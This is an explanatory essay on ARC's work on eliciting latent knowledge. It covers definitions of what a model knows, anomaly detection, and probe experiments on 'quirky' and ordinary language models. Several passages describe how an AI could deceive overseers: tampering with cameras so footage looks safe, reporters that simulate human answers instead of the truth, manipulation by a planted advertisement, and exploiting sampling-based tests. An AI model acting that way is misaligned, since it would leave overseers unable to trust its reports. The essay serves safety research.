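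Miasma, the "bad air" that people once blamed for disease, is a harder case because the human explanation is wrong. Suppose the AI attributes flu to viruses and its overseers attribute it to miasma. If ten people fall ill at a party, and miasma is the only way people can explain such a cluster, ARC would like the reporter to say that miasma was present. The word then stands for whatever actually produces these clusters. If a bioterrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter should not say that miasma was present, because the poisoner only reproduced the pattern.

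Christiano and colleagues would never accept a failure about miasma as a convincing counterexample, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements. Their preferred answer could also mislead, since a translation can preserve what people use a word to explain and still leave them with the false beliefs attached to it. Overseers who heard that miasma was present might air the room, which helps against an airborne virus, or clear away rotting rubbish, which doesn't.

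### Why clear cases might be enough

ARC's methodological argument is that border cases can wait while every strategy fails on clear ones. This works for the breaker, but less well for the other result ARC hoped for, a case showing that ELK may be impossible. In a forum discussion of ELK's computational complexity, Christiano conceded that arguments for impossibility very often rest on murky cases, where it isn't clear whether the model knows.

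Christiano and colleagues argue that people can put off the hard questions if AI keeps them safe and gives them room to become wiser. They see a good chance that narrow elicitation is therefore enough to deploy powerful AI safely. In their view, nobody will have to debate whether people are alive, healthy or happy if the future is going well, and any ambiguity about this means something has already gone wrong.

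The authors sketch how an AI could choose actions on this basis. A person compares the versions of themselves that might exist in 24 hours, and uses ELK to check that each is what it seems. If one missed a meal and the other ate, the person would rather hand over their decisions to the one who ate. That later self chooses a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting the choice, and so on. After many rounds, the last person in the chain judges the AI's action by its long-term consequences. Each person in the chain needs only mundane facts about the next step. Small errors could add up and lead the chain astray, but the authors reply that people already run this risk whenever they rely on their future selves.

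Clever manipulation could also lead the chain astray, and Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation would miss it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years after watching it, someone decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing visibly goes wrong at any point. The reporter can tell whether the people on camera are really alive, but it can't distinguish random noise from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand. For the same reason, it would miss the machines that made Bob say 7. People explain many of their own choices by little more than a whim, so the reporter may miss many such cases.

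The proposed defence doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Beforehand, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might see. The AI can predict what they would conclude after each one, and in nearly all of those futures they would think little of paperclips, so it should give little weight to the one future in which they don't. This requires the AI to work out what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, which the authors say may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

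Averaging can also give the wrong result. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, then sanity is the unusual outcome and the average favours madness. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for conditions close to those that humans are adapted to, so the AI must also judge which changes in conditions matter. The argument from safety therefore needs more than a reporter that handles clear cases. The authors call their defence plausible, and it supports only their conclusion that nobody should yet reject an approach to ELK for missing manipulation.

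People may also lack a distinction that turns out to matter. A forum post written from a logician's point of view describes a vault in 1763 that contains a lump of jade, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and the AI's plan would turn it into nephrite. The question "Is the jade still in the vault?" seems unambiguous to the owner, and the answer would still be yes after the change. But if only jadeite matters for human flourishing and the change is irreversible, wiser successors would learn of the loss too late. The post suggests the reporter should add a warning whenever its answer would depend on how people might later refine their concepts.

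### Three levels of knowing

The forum discussion of computational complexity began with a post arguing that ELK is intractable if the correct translation can be arbitrarily hard to compute. Any limit on the difficulty depends on what counts as knowledge, and the post distinguishes three levels.

At the most demanding level, the predictor knows everything that anyone could infer from its internal activity. If the predictor knows how someone has set up a row of dominoes, the reporter has to know how they will fall. This standard would protect the owner, but it credits the predictor with far more than it has worked out.

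The middle level includes only what a slightly modified version of the predictor could report. A programmer with a book on a fast sorting method knows the method in this practical sense, but one whose copy is encrypted does not. The post defines "L-knowledge" as the existence of a program that reads a record of the predictor's computation and produces two outputs. One states whether it can determine the fact in this situation, and the other gives the fact. If the program has length K and runs for time T, it must satisfy

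K + log T < L.

A program of length 6 that takes 8 units of time scores 6 + log₂ 8 = 9, so it qualifies for any L above 9. The program has to be right whenever it reports that it can answer. If it had to be right in only one situation, every yes-or-no fact would count as known, because either "always print yes" or "always print no" would give the correct answer. A program can still get around this by detecting a single situation and printing a stored answer, but describing that situation makes the program longer. The definition is also too strict, since a program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count.

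The least demanding level for a reporter covers only what the predictor knows that it knows. Someone who sincerely believes that water consists of tiny demons might still make every prediction that a chemist would. In a sense, they have the chemist's knowledge without being aware of it. The post argues that deception requires this awareness, so a reporter limited to this level might still prevent deception. The post does not formally define the level.

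Christiano replied that a model knows a fact only if it uses that fact to reduce its loss, which is the idea behind the last three of the seven criteria. This account is narrower than the middle level, which also counts information that the model never uses. Knowledge in this sense neither implies self-knowledge nor follows from it, since a model can rely on an estimate without knowing that it does. Christiano conceded that his account isn't well defined, and called this the main way in which ELK isn't well defined.

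The same account supported his hope that ELK is tractable. He argued that a translation may be arbitrarily complex, but perhaps not relative to the predictor. For example, it might need only 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, however large the predictor became. If knowledge is limited to what the predictor uses, the reporter may not need to be much more complex than the parts of the predictor that use it, plus some allowance for the human model. The definition of knowledge therefore affects whether the problem looks solvable, even though the breaker doesn't need a definition.

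Another forum post objected that his account excludes too much. Once the predictor foresees a screen in front of the camera, events behind the screen no longer affect its loss, so it wouldn't count as knowing about them. The objection fails for the fake screen that later rips, but it holds for a permanent screen, and the owner would still want to know what was happening behind it.

### Cheap interpretations

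The logician's post also challenges the idea of honest translation. In logic, an interpretation links a language's terms to things in some domain, which makes each sentence true or false. Training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation of human vocabulary, with the predictor's variables as the domain, that makes the teacher's answers true. One interpretation links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. Another might link it to the representation of eggs, if the relations between the variables happened to fit. Mismatched interpretations like this become more likely as the predictor grows relative to the number of answers.

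More answers and a preference for simplicity would rule out many of them. The post therefore describes a "Gödelizer", a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. By Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true. The Gödelizer never alters a truth value, so in a sense it translates honestly, but it gives the same answers as a human simulator.

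Christiano and colleagues point out a similar fault in an older proposal for ontology identification, which matches states of two models that evolve in the same way. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors in state X so that people take it for state Y. Under this proposal, the best match for X is Y, because that match exactly reproduces what people expect to happen next. They also acknowledge that when a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's variables, a reporter can easily make up the structure that people are looking for.

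The logician's remedy is to train the reporter on answers from experts who study pieces of the network, so that the predictor's structure affects the feedback. The post acknowledges that the reporter would also copy the experts' systematic mistakes.

The Game of Life shows how far ordinary labels can go in determining which dictionary is right. The game's rules are the same in mirror image, so a dictionary that swaps left and right fits every general law about how a D moves. A few labelled positions would show that this dictionary is wrong. But if people base their labels on the counts, no label can reveal a dictionary that is wrong only where the counts lead them to the wrong answer.

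The seven criteria for judging what a model knows would let a judge reject both the egg dictionary and the Gödelizer. A variable for eggs doesn't reliably track the diamond, and a Gödelizer that chooses new variables for each question has no single variable that does. However, the criteria apply to a question that already refers unambiguously to something in the world. The judge knows what "diamond" means, but the training process has only the labels, which may fit a variable for what the camera will show as well as they fit one for the diamond.

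## Later attempts to say what a model knows

In November 2022, Christiano described an approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that doesn't require translating the predictor's variables into human words. It starts from trusted cases in which the diamond looked safe because it was safe. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those cases. When a new plan also produces a safe-looking video, they check whether the same explanation still holds.

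### The normal reason for a picture

The pattern that needs explaining is very specific: millions of pixels are arranged to show a diamond, several cameras agree on it from different angles, and the image hardly changes from one moment to the next. ARC wants to explain this in terms of the predictor's weights and inputs, rather than by its history, in which developers trained it to match reality and real diamonds stay put. A simple predictor might have a variable for each object and assume that objects persist. A predictor that simulates physics might forecast a steady picture because photons keep bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.

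If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays steady only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the explanation based on a stable arrangement of atoms no longer applies. It also fails if the robber feeds the cameras a false image, and ARC argues that it fails even for a replica accurate to the atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the swap was a huge disturbance that someone designed to leave no trace. This approach can therefore handle a perfect copy, which was a problem for the report's seven criteria, as long as the predictor's computation tracks the swap at all.

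In general, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as the probability it gives to the diamond looking safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes that made f vary among the trusted cases. For example, if the average is 0.90 and a new plan scores 0.99, a stronger lock might account for the extra 0.09, and the trusted plans already differed in their locks. If the lock accounts for only 0.01, the other 0.08 has a new cause.

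This approach avoids having to decide whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone. The 2021 report had already used it for borderline cases such as the swapped chair, and ARC now relied on it entirely. However, it depends on the notion of an explanation, and ARC wrote that it did not yet have an adequate one. ARC did not expect to prove that a physics simulation keeps diamonds in place, so it was trying to formalise weaker arguments that new evidence can overturn. It also saw a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

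One forum commenter called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applies, and the commenter thought these two conditions could not both hold. In the commenter's view, ARC had defined "the predictor knows P" as "there is a mechanistic explanation of the outputs that starts from P in the predictor's world model", and then declared the problem solved.

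ARC's side replied that people can look for cases in which a model intuitively seems to know the difference between two mechanisms, yet no permitted explanation distinguishes them. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors without any permitted explanation that reveals the tampering. If ARC ever had a working method, it could test that method on real examples of tampering. This answers the charge of unfalsifiability, but the first test still relies on the intuition that the new approach was meant to replace, because someone has to judge that the model knows the difference before they can say that no explanation captures it.

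### Nanobots, gravity and the back burner

David Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes where the plan got stuck. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, imagines a vault whose trusted cases never involve nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so it is hard to define "abnormal" in a way that includes camera tampering but excludes this rescue. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. They couldn't resolve the disagreement because ARC had no algorithm to test and no idea what one would look like.

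ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering producing inconsistent footage. If an AI plans to falsify two cameras but falsifies only one, the cameras will show different things. An honest plan that loses half its steps may let a robber take the diamond, but both cameras will show that it is gone. Researchers could therefore have the predictor forecast the result of deleting various steps, and reject the plan if any deletion makes the footage inconsistent.

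Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several gaps. The number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a 30-step plan has about a billion subsets. If an AI hires people to do the tampering, there may be no half-finished version to find. And if the robber is also attacking the cameras, an honest AI that defends them will look as if it is tampering, because deleting half its steps leaves some cameras undefended. ARC acknowledged that it had no solution to this last problem.

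ARC also studied an easier problem in which nobody has to decide what counts as abnormal. A slow, trusted model defines the right answer, and the detector must notice when a fast, untrusted model gives a different one, without running the slow model. In chess, the slow model could be a search of every continuation and the fast one a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activity to parts of the search. So the plan has a serious technical problem even if the philosophical problem of defining "abnormal" is set aside.

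The philosophical problem of what a model knows also came up in ARC's later work on explaining models' behaviour. As Matolcsi describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), such an explanation has to stop somewhere. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and studying its weights will not uncover the history behind that. A harder case is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search for the best explanation might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never had. ARC answered that an explanation should contain as much knowledge about the world as the model does. Matolcsi worried that this might not make sense, and could not see how it applied to the small networks ARC was then studying, such as one that finds the second-largest number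 in a list.

In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had become clearer and bolder. For a purely computational system, ARC now hopes to explain everything, with an explanation about as large as the model, so it need not choose which facts to explain. For facts about the outside world, ARC would learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, on the theory that this includes everything the model could have learned. This ties knowledge to loss, much as the report's criteria do. The person who replied concedes that this part has had less attention than the rest.

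Anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's approach. A 2026 overview on ARC's website lists it as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner". The overview's author, who does not speak for all of ARC, writes that nobody has turned the hope for anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and doesn't believe anyone at ARC can explain in detail how it would work.

ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic and to train it until the estimate is low enough. ARC wants to calculate this estimate from the model's weights, because testing on sample inputs assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, and a deceptive model could exploit that. Its "matching sampling principle" is that, for any architecture, some calculation from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances of the architecture.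 ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights, and it has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC acknowledges in its overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving trained networks.

This plan also needs a function that scores outcomes as good or bad. The overview calls this the most neglected part of the agenda, and treats it as a genuine technical difficulty to tell an AI that improves the world from one that only convinces its user that things are going well. This is the diamond-and-camera problem, which ARC has postponed.

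### Alice, Bob and a planted error

ARC's 2022 post also suggested experiments. For example, a character in a story might answer a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant, and a good detector should tell these cases apart. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) built models for which they could settle such questions in advance.

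They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of two-way questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a particular wrong rule when the name is Bob. In one set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 21 + 34 he accepts 65 and rejects 55. In another, he takes the capital of a region to be its most populous city.

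Mallen and Belrose then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on only Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. The best type of probe averaged 72%. The models' own answers scored 59% on these questions in Bob's role, and 80% on hard questions in Alice's. The probe's advantage varied a lot by task. On addition, the probe scored 72% and Bob's answers scored 30%. On capitals, where Bob's rule works quite well, his answers scored 86% and the probe scored 72%.

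The same experiment included a simple form of anomaly detection. Mallen and Belrose recorded probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case lay from that pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 94%, by the same measure as before, without any formal notion of explanation. The score was nearly perfect on arithmetic and 78% on science questions.

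These tests distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what the model is about to output. Both fit Alice's labels, but they give different answers when Bob appears. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output.

Mallen and Belrose's experiment does not separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because it has no labeller who is right about the easy cases and fooled by the hard ones. Alice is right about both. Bob is wrong about easy questions too, so Alice's labels already penalise a probe that follows his rule, whereas in ARC's vault example the labels never penalise the simulator. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge a related gap, which is that they did not focus on models that always use a mechanism unconnected to the truth but go wrong only where people can't check. They suggest training models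 on more natural labelling errors, perhaps with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are unreliable, which would come closer to ARC's problem.

A closer imitation of the vault is possible but may be too easy. ARC proposed a grid on which a robot and a robber push around rocks and a diamond, watched by two cameras and a pressure plate. It expected ordinary training to work there, since the simulator would probably have no advantage over the translator in such a simple world. Success would therefore reveal little about a vault where the simulator has the advantage. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, calls the philosophy of ELK sensible but reports difficulty turning it into experiments on current models.

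*MechELK* (2026) still includes quirky models among its three benchmarks and scores a method by how often the answer it extracts is true, so it has the same limits as they do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the two reporters more directly. Its method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, with that quality stated in the input, and at deployment seeks the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. A breaker could reply that the model might extrapolate to the answers of an extremely careful human, who would still miss tampering that no human understands.

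### Knowledge as a ranking

Stronger recent evidence that models contain more than they output comes from ordinary models that nobody had trained to answer wrongly. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also give an explicit definition of knowledge. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and pair each correct answer with each wrong one. Then choose a method that uses the model to give every answer a score. The model's knowledge, relative to that method, is

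K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs),

averaged over different wordings of the question. If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and internal if it can also use the model's intermediate computation. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

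One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model, Gemma 2 9B, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it true | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
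| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the score is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so by this definition the model knows the fact perfectly, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

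Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe measured more knowledge than any external method they tried, for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked all the answers correctly even though the model had produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer less than a 1% probability.

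Some knowledge that looks hidden comes out when people ask the model differently. Asking it to judge a proposed answer revealed more than asking it to generate one, and this explains much of Llama's small gap. The definition covers every external method, but the experiment used only three, so a better way of asking might close more of the gap.

Perfect knowledge in this sense can also be rather weak. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being correct, so with a 50% cutoff it would have rejected all six answers. K shows only that it scored the right answers above the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues chose rankings partly because a model can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one, and ranking all the candidate answers to a question is a better test of whether it knows the right one than judging each statement separately. The ranking still doesn't show that the model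 could act on the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues require only that a scoring method can extract the ranking. The ELK report also requires that the model use the fact to achieve a lower loss. In the Volvo example, the model still gave "BMW" a 76% probability, so the information the probe reads was not helping when the model answered. It may help elsewhere, for instance in predicting text about buses, but K doesn't measure that.

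A powerful enough scoring method could also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this by using a linear probe and not training it on the facts they test. The limit on programs in the forum definition of "L-knowledge" served the same purpose. In both cases, what counts as the model's knowledge depends on how much work someone may do to extract it.

This experiment doesn't distinguish between the two reporters either. A language model marked the answers against a reference database, so the truth and what well-informed people believe were the same for every question. A probe could have scored just as well by learning to recognise what such people would say as by learning to recognise the truth.

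### The forecasts after five years

Christiano had estimated a 25% chance of major progress on worst-case ELK within a year. About a year after the report, ARC had awarded prizes but not the largest one, and had moved to an approach whose central term it couldn't define. By most standards that isn't major progress. His forecast made this outcome the more likely one, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was.

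It is still unknown whether the worst case is solvable, which was given a 50% chance. ARC has not found a strategy that survives every counterexample, or a case that shows the problem to be impossible. Its later difficulties are some evidence against a solution, but stronger evidence against this particular approach.

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate is about whether one organisation will finish a different and larger project in time. It does not revise the 50%, which was about whether a solution exists. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanations is tractable. If ARC is going to fail,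 he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.
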